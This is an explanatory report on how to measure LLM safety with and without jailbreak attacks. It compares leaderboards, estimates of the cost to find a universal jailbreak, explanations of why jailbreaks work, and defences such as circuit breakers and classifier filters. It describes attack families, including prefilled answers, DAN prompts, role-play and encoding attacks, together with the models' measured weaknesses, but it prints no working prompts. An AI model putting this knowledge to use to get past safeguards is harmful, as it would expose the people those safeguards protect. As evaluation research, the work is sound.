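Reasoning made Grok safer on both tests, by 10 points on single messages and 45 points in conversations. But it made the small models described earlier less safe, both with and without attack.

Larger models didn't always do better either. Attacks on the full GPT-5.4 succeeded 24.68% of the time, about twice as often as attacks on the smaller Mini (12.18%) and Nano (12.61%) versions. A more capable model might follow a manipulative conversation more closely, as GPT-4 followed misleading instructions more precisely than GPT-3.5. But the developer may have trained the three versions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

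### The cost of finding an attack that works

Average success rates measure how well a given set of attacks works overall, but a determined attacker will search for one good attack and use it repeatedly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, therefore estimates how much that search would cost.

FAR.AI built software that combines known elements of jailbreaks into many different attacks, and used it to send four leading models several hundred thousand prompts with harmful requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among other threats. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak *universal* if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject area. The cost to break a model is an estimate of what someone using the software would spend to find a universal jailbreak.

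| Model | Estimated cost to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyber attacks, $58 for all subjects |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |

Cost to break and average success rate can give very different pictures of the same model. Let *q* be the share of possible attacks that are universal and *c* the cost of trying one. An attacker who picks attacks at random will need 1/*q* tries on average, so

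expected cost to break = *c* / *q*

Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks, each costing $1 to try, and three models respond to them as follows:

| Model | Results of the 1,000 attacks | Average success rate | Expected cost to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Each works on 2% of requests | 2% | No universal jailbreak exists |
| Y | 20 work on every request, the rest on none | 2% | About $50 |
| Z | Each works on half of requests | 50% | No universal jailbreak exists |

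Models X and Y have the same average, but an attacker can reliably break Y's safeguards for about $50. Model Z seems as secure as X when measured by cost, yet it gives harmful help half the time. Neither measure can replace the other. The average would also hide an easy way to attack a real model, GPT-OSS-120B. Half of the *Jailbreak Foundry* attacks failed completely against it, but one usually succeeded.

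Models with similar average attack success rates can also differ widely in the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. If each attempt costs about the same on both models, the difference between $58 and $14,000 means that universal jailbreaks are at least 240 times rarer in one than in the other, though both could have average success rates of only a few per cent.

A search that finds no universal jailbreak can only set a lower limit on the cost of finding one. If none of *n* randomly chosen attacks is universal, the share of universal attacks is probably below 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% interval). After 3,000 failures at $1 each, an attacker can conclude that universal jailbreaks are probably rarer than one in 1,000, so finding one this way would probably cost more than about $1,000 on average.

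A more skilled attacker may also need far fewer tries. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* bases its main figures on a low-effort attacker, and estimates that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. If expertise helps more against some models than others, the cost ranking could depend on the attacker's skill.

These results are stronger evidence for general robustness than any average could be. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weaker models and none for the two stronger ones. If jailbreaks depended only on chance weaknesses that were equally common in every model, a search this large would have found some in all four. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak covering every subject cost only 2.4 times as much as one for the weakest subject, which suggests that the model's weakness extended beyond one kind of harm.

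Many of the hundreds of successful jailbreaks may exploit the same few weaknesses, because the software recombines the same elements. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence. A developer might close many of these gaps at once and greatly raise the cost to break the model, without making it more robust to unfamiliar attacks. FAR.AI also held back some attacks and did not claim to have covered every kind.

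The cost reflects all of a system's safeguards, which can include filters on requests and answers as well as the model's training. A filter on answers could protect against many attacks even if the model behind it has many specific weaknesses, because differently disguised requests may lead to similar harmful answers. Companies may also guard against requests about weapons and cyber attacks more heavily than other subjects, so a high cost to break in those areas would be weak evidence of how the same system handles requests for hate speech or fraud.

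### When different attacks pick out the same models

Cisco and FAR.AI used different methods and different versions of the models, but their results agree about four companies. The Grok and Gemini models were weaker than the OpenAI and Anthropic models in Cisco's single-message tests, its conversation tests and FAR.AI's search. Two unrelated tests would have the same weaker pair one time in six by chance, so the agreement is only suggestive. Anthropic's models also had the lowest unsafe rate on the reworded requests in the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*.

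There are clear exceptions within companies. Gemini 3 Flash withstood nearly all the jailbreaks in one *ForesightSafety Bench* test but failed on most of the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*. Nova 2 Lite failed on a third of Cisco's single-message attacks but had the best result of all 15 models on the multi-turn attacks.

General robustness and specific weaknesses can both exist, and how closely attacks agree will then depend on which models are in the comparison. Suppose a model's attack success rate is the sum of a general level, which is the same for every attack, and a separate amount for each attack. If these parts are unrelated and the separate amounts have the same spread for every attack, the correlation between two attacks is

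correlation = *G*² / (*G*² + *S*²)

where *G* is the standard deviation of the general level across models and *S* is the standard deviation of the attack-specific part. Say that *S* is 10 percentage points. Overall success rates had a standard deviation of about 24 points in Cisco's conversations and about 5 points among the models that Chang and colleagues trained. Using those figures as rough values of *G* gives a correlation of 0.85 among the commercial models and 0.20 among the small ones, with exactly the same amount of attack-specific weakness in both groups.

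One attack test can therefore help predict which model will be more robust to another attack when their scores differ as much as those of Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning (88.30%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (11.16%). It is little help in choosing between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini (12.18%), because a different attack could easily reverse their order.

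## Training experiments and the mechanisms behind a split

Experiments that change one part of a model's training or safeguards can test whether default safety and safety under attack have different causes. If the causes differ, some changes should affect one safety score much more than the other. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that could produce this split.

### Competing objectives and gaps in coverage

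The most influential explanations date from 2023, when GPT-4 was new. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attack can make these aims conflict. The request for a bedtime story in the detective novel example works this way. The second is *mismatched generalisation*, which arises because pretraining data are much broader than safety training data. A model may know enough Swahili to answer a question in it without ever having learned to refuse in that language.

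These explanations have different implications for whether robustness to attack is a separate trait. If objectives compete, a stronger tendency to refuse should make a model safer on both plain and attacked requests, as we would expect if safety were a single trait. If safety training has gaps, a model can be very safe on the inputs the training covered and unsafe on others, and more training on plain requests may do little against attacks.

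Wei and colleagues designed attacks around both ideas and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, most of which both models had refused when asked plainly. When they replaced the part of one attack that made refusal awkward with a neutral phrase, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. This is better evidence for competing objectives than the success rate, because it identifies the part of the attack that mattered.

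*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) relates both ideas to the kinds of language that a model's training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation from a test that combines attacks a model withstands one at a time.

### Behaviour that training suppresses but doesn't remove

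Also in 2023, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave a mathematical reason to expect good default scores to fail under attack. They treat a model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight α is small in a model with good safety training. A prompt changes the weights, because text that is likelier under one component makes that component likelier to produce what comes next. After a prompt *s*, Bayes' rule gives

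odds of the bad component = α / (1 − α) × P₋(*s*) / P₊(*s*)

Wolf and colleagues assume that the components remain distinguishable however long the text grows. Each sentence typical of the bad component then multiplies the odds, on average, by at least about e^β, where β measures how different the components are. If the factor is exactly e^β, the odds reach even after about

*n* = ln((1 − α) / α) / β sentences

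With β = 1 and α = 0.001, the prompt needed to bring out bad behaviour is about 7 sentences long. Reducing α to one in a million raises this only to 14. A developer could therefore make bad behaviour a thousand times rarer by default while only doubling the length of the prompt needed to bring it out. Wolf and colleagues also found preliminary signs that safety training increases β. If β doubled while α fell to one in a million, the required length would stay at 7 sentences, and only the default score would improve.

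The theorem shows that a suitable prompt exists for any α above zero if its assumptions hold. It doesn't show that an attacker could find the prompt cheaply, so it is compatible with FAR.AI's unsuccessful searches costing more than $14,000. Real models also accept only a limited amount of text and may not divide neatly into two components. Wolf and colleagues checked some of their assumptions on Meta's LLaMA models, and the results support the mechanism in those models but don't establish it for others.

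*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) addresses a different limit, on how much training can improve a model's behaviour for a given departure from the original model. It finds that generating several answers and keeping the best comes close to this limit. A model could reach that limit and still be vulnerable to the prompts that Wolf and colleagues describe.

### Shallow refusals

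A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens, where a refusal begins. In one of its case studies, a model without safety training became roughly as safe as a model with it when its answers were made more likely to start with a refusal. A model that depends on those first tokens can refuse plain harmful requests, but if something makes it start its answer another way, little else stops it from complying.

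Tests that supply the start of the answer show how large this effect can be. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, gave unsafe answers to 12.4% of plain requests but 84.9% of the time when the attacker had written the start of its answer. Two models could have the same default score but differ greatly in how well they recover from a bad start.

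*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request and record a decision before it answers, with the aim of making early safety decisions less fragile. Training normally changes the model's token probabilities most at the opening of the refusal. With this method, the change spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. The safety decision still comes early, but it no longer depends on a few words of refusal.

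### Recognising harm and refusing

To refuse a harmful request, a model must recognise the harm and act on it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found different internal signals for these two steps. A model's internal activations (the numbers it computes at each token) group requests by whether they are harmful at the end of the user's instruction, and by whether the model will refuse them at the fixed markers that chat software adds after the instruction. Removing those markers reduced refusals of harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9% in a Llama 3 model and from 98.0% to 81.3% in a Qwen2 model.

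The grouping could be a coincidence, so the researchers also pushed the activations along each direction. In a task designed to separate the two signals, the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction had opposite effects on the model's reply. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it, which may help explain why transplanting the refusal signal between Chang and colleagues' models changed only part of the models' pattern of weaknesses.

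A model needs both signals to refuse a plain request, and an attack could disrupt either one by hiding the harm or suppressing the refusal. The signals therefore don't correspond to the scores for default safety and safety under attack. They suggest where safeguards can fail, but only an intervention can show whether one change affects both scores.

### Training on plain requests, attacked requests or both

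*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the WildJailbreak dataset, provides the most useful training comparison. It fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 300,000 general examples with refusals removed, then trained other versions with different sets of safety examples added. WildJailbreak contains plain requests and requests phrased as jailbreaks, and each kind includes harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar.

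The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses to plain requests from HarmBench, to new WildJailbreak attacks, and to DAN prompts, a separate collection of human-written jailbreaks. The last column gives the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused when they were disguised like WildJailbreak attacks.

| Safety examples added | Plain | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN prompts | Disguised harmless requests refused |
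|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Plain only, no harmless examples | 5.0 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 2.0 |
| Attacked only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Attacked only, no harmless examples | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 54.8 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |
| Older public safety data | 66.0 | 67.7 | 27.3 | 0.4 |

Training on plain requests nearly eliminated unsafe responses to such requests, but it lowered the rate of unsafe responses to WildJailbreak attacks by only 13.5 percentage points. Training on adversarial requests lowered that rate by 68.5 points. It also reduced unsafe responses to plain requests, though by less than training on plain requests did.

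The model trained on plain requests gave fewer unsafe responses to plain requests than the model trained on attacks (1.9% against 20.8%), but far more under attack (57.5% against 2.5%). If both scores measured one trait, the model with more of it should have done better on both. Chance can't explain the reversal, since even the smaller difference is between 3 unsafe responses and 33, out of the 159 requests implied by the HarmBench percentages.

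The result fits mismatched generalisation well, because each model was safest on requests like those in its training. Competing objectives explain less of the result. All versions learned from the same general examples, yet training on attacks removed most of the vulnerability to similar attacks. The model trained on attacks must still have a conflict between helping and refusing, but that conflict no longer determines how it responds to those attacks.

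The reversal did not appear on JailbreakTrigger, a test of simple jailbreak templates. The model trained on plain requests refused 79.8% of prompts and the one trained on attacks refused 80.0%, up from 60.0% without safety examples. Training on plain requests thus seems to work against attacks that resemble plain requests, but to lose its effect as the disguise becomes more elaborate.

The row for older public data comes closest to showing a change in the attacked score alone. Those data included DAN prompts, and the rate of unsafe responses to DAN prompts fell by 38.7 points. Responses to plain requests became no safer and perhaps slightly less safe. Safety under the WildJailbreak attacks also changed little, so the model had learned to resist a particular set of jailbreaks rather than attacks in general.

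### Acting on the harmful answer

Training on attacks has the obvious weakness that developers can't anticipate every disguise. Zou and colleagues instead targeted what the disguises have in common, the harmful answer. Their method, *circuit breaking*, changes a model so that its activations go off course when it begins to produce harmful text. Training minimises

loss = *c*ₛ × max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)) + *c*ᵣ × ‖*h* − *h*′‖

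Here *h* is the original model's activations and *h*′ is those of the model in training. The first term uses harmful text and pushes the new activations towards a right angle to the old ones, where the cosine is zero. The second term uses ordinary text and keeps the new activations close to the old ones. The weight *c*ₛ falls during training while *c*ᵣ rises. For models that already refuse well, the researchers removed the harmful requests from the training examples and kept the answers, so that the effect would not depend on how someone asked.

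The method was meant to protect against attacks, but it also made the models safer by default. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unsafe responses to plain requests fell from 12.4% to 1.2%, and the average rate across nine attacks fell from 40.9% to 4.1%. In a small model from Mistral, the rates fell from 57.8% to 4.9% by default and from 78.9% to 10.3% under attack. When the attacker supplied the start of the answer, the Llama model's rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, as one would expect if the safeguard no longer depended on the first few tokens.

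Circuit breakers also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Refusals on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for the Llama model and from 2.0% to 3.4% for the Mistral model. Scores on general ability tests hardly changed. However, Schwinn (2024) warned in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original tests may have overestimated the method's robustness, because a modified attack with access to the model's internals succeeded every time.

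A newer method also improves both scores, without any training. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, studied models that reason before answering. The reasoning often included a question about whether the request was acceptable when the response was safe, but almost never when it was unsafe. Their method, SafeRemind, inserts such a question into the reasoning at a point where the model becomes confident about its next token.

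SafeRemind raised the default safety score of DeepSeek-R1 7B, a small reasoning model, from 53% to 90%, and its average score under four attacks from 57.8% to 91.5%. A reminder could only have had this effect if the model could already recognise much of the harm, which fits the finding that recognition and refusal are separate. However, refusals of harmless requests that look harmful also rose, from 4.4% to 19.2%, so some of the gain may come from greater general caution.

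### Filters around the model

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that run alongside a language model without changing it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content, used a language model to generate examples of each, and trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. The answer classifier runs as the model writes and can stop it partway. The rules concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the classifiers could not have improved a score for hate speech, for example.

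Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. A filter that strict can withstand attacks without being good at recognising harm.

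An improved set of classifiers for chemical weapons is better evidence that filters can separate attacks from ordinary requests. It blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers, and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The main results don't cover harmful requests made without a jailbreak. If the model already refuses nearly all of these without classifiers, its default score has little room to show any improvement.

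Sharma and colleagues also compared versions of the system on a sample of prompts from the prototype's attackers. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to about 14%. With both classifiers, the rate was 0.5%. The attackers wrote these prompts to get past the classifiers, often by making the questions look innocent, so the small effect of ordinary training may not hold for other attacks.

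*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which refuses much less. It adds classifiers that read each answer together with the request. The final system flagged 0.05% of Claude's ordinary traffic during a month-long trial. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on an older design. A vulnerability counted as serious if the attack drew answers to more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

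The improvement in robustness is less certain than the fall in refusals. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce 3.7 serious vulnerabilities, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Bounties and target questions also changed between tests. No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system, although experts outside the bounty programme had found some for an intermediate version.

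An external classifier makes the system more resistant to attack without changing the model itself. Removing the classifiers leaves the same model, which blocked 14% of attempts without them. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar argument when they compare filters guarding different Claude models, concluding that the filter largely determines how robust the system is.

Their final system is harder to classify because its first stage reads the guarded model's activations. The system therefore relies on what the model has learned about harm, but it acts from outside the model and doesn't change its weights. Circuit breakers do change the weights, so they stay with any copy of the model. Someone choosing a chatbot needs the score for the whole system, while someone who plans to download a model, or wants to know what its training achieved, needs the score without filters.

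### Recognising the attack rather than the harm

A good score under attack can also mean that a model was trained on that attack. Before Zou and colleagues modified it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 12.4% of plain requests, but to only 8.3% with jailbreaks written by people and 3.7% with AutoDAN, a program that develops prompts from such jailbreaks. The model was not robust in general, since its unsafe rate was 44.5% under an attack that optimises strings of characters and higher still when the attacker supplied the start of its answer. One plausible explanation is that Meta had trained it on well-known jailbreaks.

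The WildJailbreak comparison tests this explanation more directly because it includes harmless requests in the same disguises. The model trained only on disguised harmful requests responded unsafely to 1.0% of new WildJailbreak attacks, the lowest rate in the table. But it also refused 54.8% of the disguised harmless requests, so it had largely learned to reject the disguise. It responded unsafely to 44.3% of DAN prompts, no better than the model trained on plain requests.

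Adding harmless requests with attack-style disguises to the training data reduced refusals of such requests to 2.8% and unsafe responses to DAN prompts to 16.0%. To do well on these examples, a model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones despite the disguise, and that ability seems to carry over to other disguises. Having more training examples may also have helped, regardless of their content.

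A model can appear safer under attack for reasons other than recognising a template, as the negative resilience gaps in the MLCommons results also suggest. Kim and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 7B without any defence, with the following results. They used a language model to judge whether each response was safe, and separately counted the responses that contained typical refusal phrases.

| Attack | Judged safe | Contains a refusal phrase |
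|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 52% |
| Nested role-play | 62% | 8% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 68% | 13% |
| Optimised strings of characters | 57% | 33% |
| Evolved jailbreak prompts | 44% | 44% |

The share of responses judged safe rose under three of the four attacks, but refusals fell under all four. If the model had recognised the attacks and rejected them, refusals should have increased. Under nested role-play, at least 54% of all responses were judged safe but contained no refusal phrase. These results fit better with the other explanations for negative gaps, which are that the model misunderstood the request or the judge made an error.

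The gains are also uncertain. Judging by the percentages, the test probably used about 100 requests, so a rise from 53% to 57% or 62% could be chance. A newer version of the judge rated 73% of the responses to plain requests safe, up from 53% with the older version, and this difference is larger than any attack produced. So these results provide little evidence that attacks made the model more robust.

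Default scores have a similar problem. Golchin and Wetter found in *Intent Laundering* (2026) that plain benchmarks partly reward models for recognising alarming words.

### Which interventions moved which score

The interventions started from very different scores, so comparing falls in percentage points can be misleading. The table below also gives the shift towards safety in log-odds. For circuit breakers and the two methods tested on DeepSeek-R1 7B, the figures under attack are averages over several attacks. SafeChain, another method in Kim and colleagues' tests, trains a model on examples of safe reasoning.

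| Intervention | Unsafe by default | Unsafe under attack | Shift by default | Shift under attack | Score that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain examples only | 59.1% → 1.9% | 71.0% → 57.5% | 4.3 | 0.6 | Mainly default |
| Attacked examples only | 59.1% → 20.8% | 71.0% → 2.5% | 1.7 | 4.6 | Both, mainly under attack |
| All four kinds of example | 59.1% → 3.1% | 71.0% → 1.7% | 3.8 | 5.0 | Both |
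| Older public data, DAN prompts | 59.1% → 66.0% | 66.0% → 27.3% | −0.3 | 1.6 | Under attack |
| Circuit breakers, Llama | 12.4% → 1.2% | 40.9% → 4.1% | 2.5 | 2.8 | Both |
| Circuit breakers, Mistral | 57.8% → 4.9% | 78.9% → 10.3% | 3.3 | 3.5 | Both |
| SafeRemind | 47.0% → 10.0% | 42.3% → 8.5% | 2.1 | 2.1 | Both |
| SafeChain | 47.0% → 26.0% | 42.3% → 29.3% | 0.9 | 0.6 | Both |
| Constitutional Classifiers, improved version | No headline figure | 86% → under 5% | Unknown | At least 4.8 | Under attack; default unknown |

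In psychology, a *double dissociation* occurs when one intervention changes one ability but not another, and a different intervention does the reverse. These results don't show one, because nothing in the table changed the default score alone. Training on plain examples helped somewhat against attacks, and training on attacked examples cut unsafe responses to plain requests by almost two thirds. The older public data changed only the attacked score, and only for one collection of jailbreaks.

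A single trait still can't explain the WildJailbreak results. In the one-trait equation from the discussion of factor analysis, training shifts the log-odds on attacked requests by *a* times the shift on plain ones, and *a* depends on the attack rather than the training. The results of training on plain examples imply that *a* is about 0.14, but those of training on attacked examples imply about 2.7, nearly twenty times as much. Each row may rest on a single training run, and separately trained models differ somewhat by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

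Circuit breakers and SafeRemind, on the other hand, shifted both scores by almost equal amounts. Both methods act on the model's answer or the reasoning that leads to it, where how a request is disguised matters less. The two scores therefore seem to share some causes but not others. How readily a model stops itself from producing harmful content affects both, while the range of requests in its safety training can affect one much more than the other.

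The evidence for separate causes comes from one small model that is several years old, and it is strongest for attacks that resemble the training examples. It shows that developers can train resistance to a family of attacks largely separately from default safety. It is less clear whether they can train general robustness the same way. The best evidence that they can is the model's improvement on DAN prompts after training on harmful and harmless WildJailbreak attacks, but WildJailbreak's tactics came from real users' conversations, some of which probably resembled the DAN prompts.

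## How to read an aggregate trust score

An *aggregate trust score* combines several safety or trustworthiness tests into one number or grade. Training can raise a model's default safety much more than its safety under attack, or the reverse, so the meaning of the score depends on how much of it comes from tests of each. HELM Safety measures default safety almost entirely, DecodingTrust mixes the two, and MLCommons grades them separately.

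### HELM Safety: a mean over five datasets

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) scores each model on five datasets and takes the unweighted mean, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is safer.

| Dataset | What it contains | Attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Multiple-choice questions that test for social bias | No |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Blunt, obviously harmful requests | No |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests of many kinds | Not on the leaderboard |
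| AnthropicRedTeam | Messages from people trying to make earlier models misbehave | Yes, old ones |
| XSTest | Harmless requests that sound dangerous, and harmful look-alikes | No |

Kaiyom and colleagues describe HarmBench as a test of jailbreaking techniques. But according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, the leaderboard sends each request directly, while the original benchmark applies 16 attack methods to the requests. AnthropicRedTeam is therefore the only source of attacks. According to Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, HELM reuses its old conversations as a fixed set of items. HELM does not adapt them to the model under test, and nearly every model passes.

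A high HELM mean is reasonable evidence that a model refuses plain harmful requests, but weak evidence that it resists attack. Because the datasets are weighted equally, a high score on one can also offset a low score on another. A model that loses 25 points on HarmBench loses only 5 points on the mean, and a 25-point gain on the bias questions would cancel that loss.

The HELM mean has one advantage over a pure refusal score, because a model that refuses everything loses points on XSTest's harmless requests. But HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026 with no new evaluations planned, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, so buyers will not find the newest models on the leaderboard.

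### DecodingTrust: both conditions inside each score

The DecodingTrust leaderboard, which Hugging Face's *An Introduction to AI Secure LLM Safety Leaderboard* (2024) presents, covers eight "perspectives": toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy, machine ethics, fairness and three kinds of robustness. The weight of the attacked condition differs from one perspective to the next:

- Toxicity gives equal weight to results with ordinary and hostile system prompts.
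- Stereotype bias averages one ordinary and two hostile system prompts, so attacks make up two thirds of the score.
- Machine ethics averages two accuracy scores on standard questions with two scores under attack.
- Adversarial robustness uses only perturbed inputs.

Readers can't tell from an average over the eight scores alone how much of it measures behaviour under attack. An equally weighted average of the published scores would put Llama 2 7B Chat first with 74.7, ahead of GPT-3.5 (72.5) and GPT-4 (69.2). Much of Llama's lead comes from its score of 100 for fairness, which three much weaker models also received. *DecodingTrust* cautions that a model can score high on fairness and still make poor predictions. A model that gives everyone the same answer treats groups equally even if that answer is useless.

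### MLCommons: two grades on one scale

MLCommons gives each system a Safety grade for plain requests and a Jailbreak Resistance grade for attacked ones. As Maple and colleagues explain, both grades depend on

relative rate = system's unsafe rate / reference system's unsafe rate

The reference is the system with the second-best default score among those with at most 31 billion parameters. Its default unsafe rate is the divisor for both grades. The last column of the table below gives the cut-offs from MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which imply that the reference's default unsafe rate is about 15.4%.

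| Grade | Rule | Unsafe rate in v0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Unsafe rate of 0.1% or less, whatever the reference | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Relative rate up to 0.5 | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | 3 or more | 46.3% or more |

A pair of grades shows whether a system's grade drops under attack. The average system in v0.5 would get Good by default, with an unsafe rate of 20.1%, and Fair under attack, with a rate of 39.9%. But the bands are so wide that one Good system can be unsafe three times as often as another. A grade can also change because the reference changed, even if the system did not. With a reference rate of 5%, a system that is unsafe 10% of the time would be Fair rather than Good.

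Dividing by a reference also removes only some of the judge's errors. If the judge misses a fifth of each system's unsafe responses, both rates shrink by a fifth and the ratio stays the same. False alarms don't cancel. Suppose the reference system is truly unsafe 2% of the time and another system 10%, a ratio of 5 that would earn a grade of Poor. A judge that catches every unsafe response but also flags a fifth of the safe ones will measure rates of 21.6% and 28%. The ratio falls to 1.3 and the grade rises to Good.

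### Two models with the same average

Suppose model A scores 99 by default and 60 under attack, while model B scores 80 and 79. Both average 79.5. Let *p* be the share of harmful requests that arrive as attacks. The percentages of unsafe responses to harmful requests are then

A: 1 × (1 − *p*) + 40 × *p* = 1 + 39*p*

B: 20 × (1 − *p*) + 21 × *p* = 20 + *p*

| Share of attacks | A unsafe | B unsafe |
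|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.95% | 20.05% |
| 50% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| 90% | 36.1% | 20.9% |

Model A is safer when *p*, the share of harmful requests that are attacks, is below 0.5, and B is safer when it is above. An equally weighted average is the right summary only for someone who expects half of all harmful requests to be attacks. The two models would get different grades on MLCommons' v0.5 scale, with A rated Very Good by default and Fair under attack, and B rated Good on both.

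DecodingTrust's toxicity scores contain a real pair of this kind. Higher scores mean less toxic text, and the score for each condition is an average over four sets of prompts.

| Model | Ordinary system prompt | Hostile system prompt | Published toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.8 | 6.5 | 41 |
| MPT-7B | 55.9 | 25.0 | 40 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 79.4 | 80.2 | 80 |

GPT-4 was much less toxic than MPT-7B, a small open model, when given an ordinary system prompt, and much more toxic when given a hostile one. From their published scores, though, the two models look equally toxic.

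The share of attacks at which two models are equally safe can differ from one half. In *ForesightSafety Bench*'s test of basic harmful content, Qwen3-Max was unsafe about 0.3% of the time by default and 11.1% under attack, while Gemini 3 Flash was unsafe 3.3% of the time by default and 1.7% under attack. On those figures, Gemini is safer when attacks make up more than about 24% of harmful requests.

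Counting unsafe responses also treats them all as equally bad. If an unsafe response to an attacker does *w* times as much harm as one to a plain request, models A and B do equal harm when

*p* = 1 / (1 + *w*)

With *w* = 10, B becomes the better choice once attacks exceed about 9% of harmful requests. People who make the effort to disguise a request may well be more likely to act on the answer, so even a small share of attacks can matter a great deal.

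### When the attacker chooses the attack

The calculation above averages over attacks, as though attackers picked methods at random. But a determined attacker tries several and keeps the one that works. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) measured the difference by running one encoding attack in 36 settings, with the same 100 harmful requests each time.

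| Model | Average over settings | Best single setting | Requests broken by at least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The average success rate describes an attacker who picks a setting at random. An attacker who knows the best setting will succeed at the rate in the middle column, and one who tries all 36 settings on every request will succeed at the rate in the last column. For Mistral-7B, the average would suggest an under-attack safety score of 84%, although every request succeeded under at least one setting.

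In this case, the average ranks the three models correctly, but it can misrank models whose weaknesses are uneven. Suppose each of ten attacks succeeds 10% of the time on one model, while on another model, nine of them always fail and the tenth succeeds 90% of the time. The second model has the lower average attack success rate, 9% against 10%, but a determined attacker can exploit it far more easily.

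Against such an attacker, the score under the most effective attack is a better guide. However, this score gets worse as testers try more attacks, so a model can look weak because it was tested thoroughly. The highest of 36 noisy results is also probably an overestimate. Testers should pick the strongest attack on one set of requests and measure it on another, using the same attacks and number of tries for every model. FAR.AI's cost to break directly accounts for the attacker's effort.

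Some of the successes in the last column may come from repetition alone. Nguyen and colleagues sent unchanged requests several times and found an apparent success rate of 100% when they checked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model judged the answers. Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, 36 independent tries will produce at least one false alarm for 52% of requests. That probably isn't the main explanation for Mistral-7B, because 15 of its 36 settings produced no successes.

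### Matching the score to the use

The default score matters most for a consumer assistant with few attackers, such as a homework helper for registered pupils. Nearly all harmful requests will be plain, so model A would be a better choice than B. The test should include misspellings and the languages its users speak, because pupils will produce those without intending an attack. Frequently refusing harmless questions would also be a serious fault in this product, and neither a default safety score nor a resilience gap measures it.

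The operator of a public interface open to misuse needs both the default score and the under-attack score. Most people who try to misuse it will probably copy a jailbreak rather than invent one, so an average over well-known attacks is useful, provided the publisher also gives results for each attack family. A company that builds on someone else's model should test its own system prompt, since even a short one can change which model does best under attack. It should also allow for repeated tries, since a 2% chance of success per attempt gives about a 98% chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts. Blocking accounts after repeated attempts may therefore help as much as a few more points on the under-attack score.

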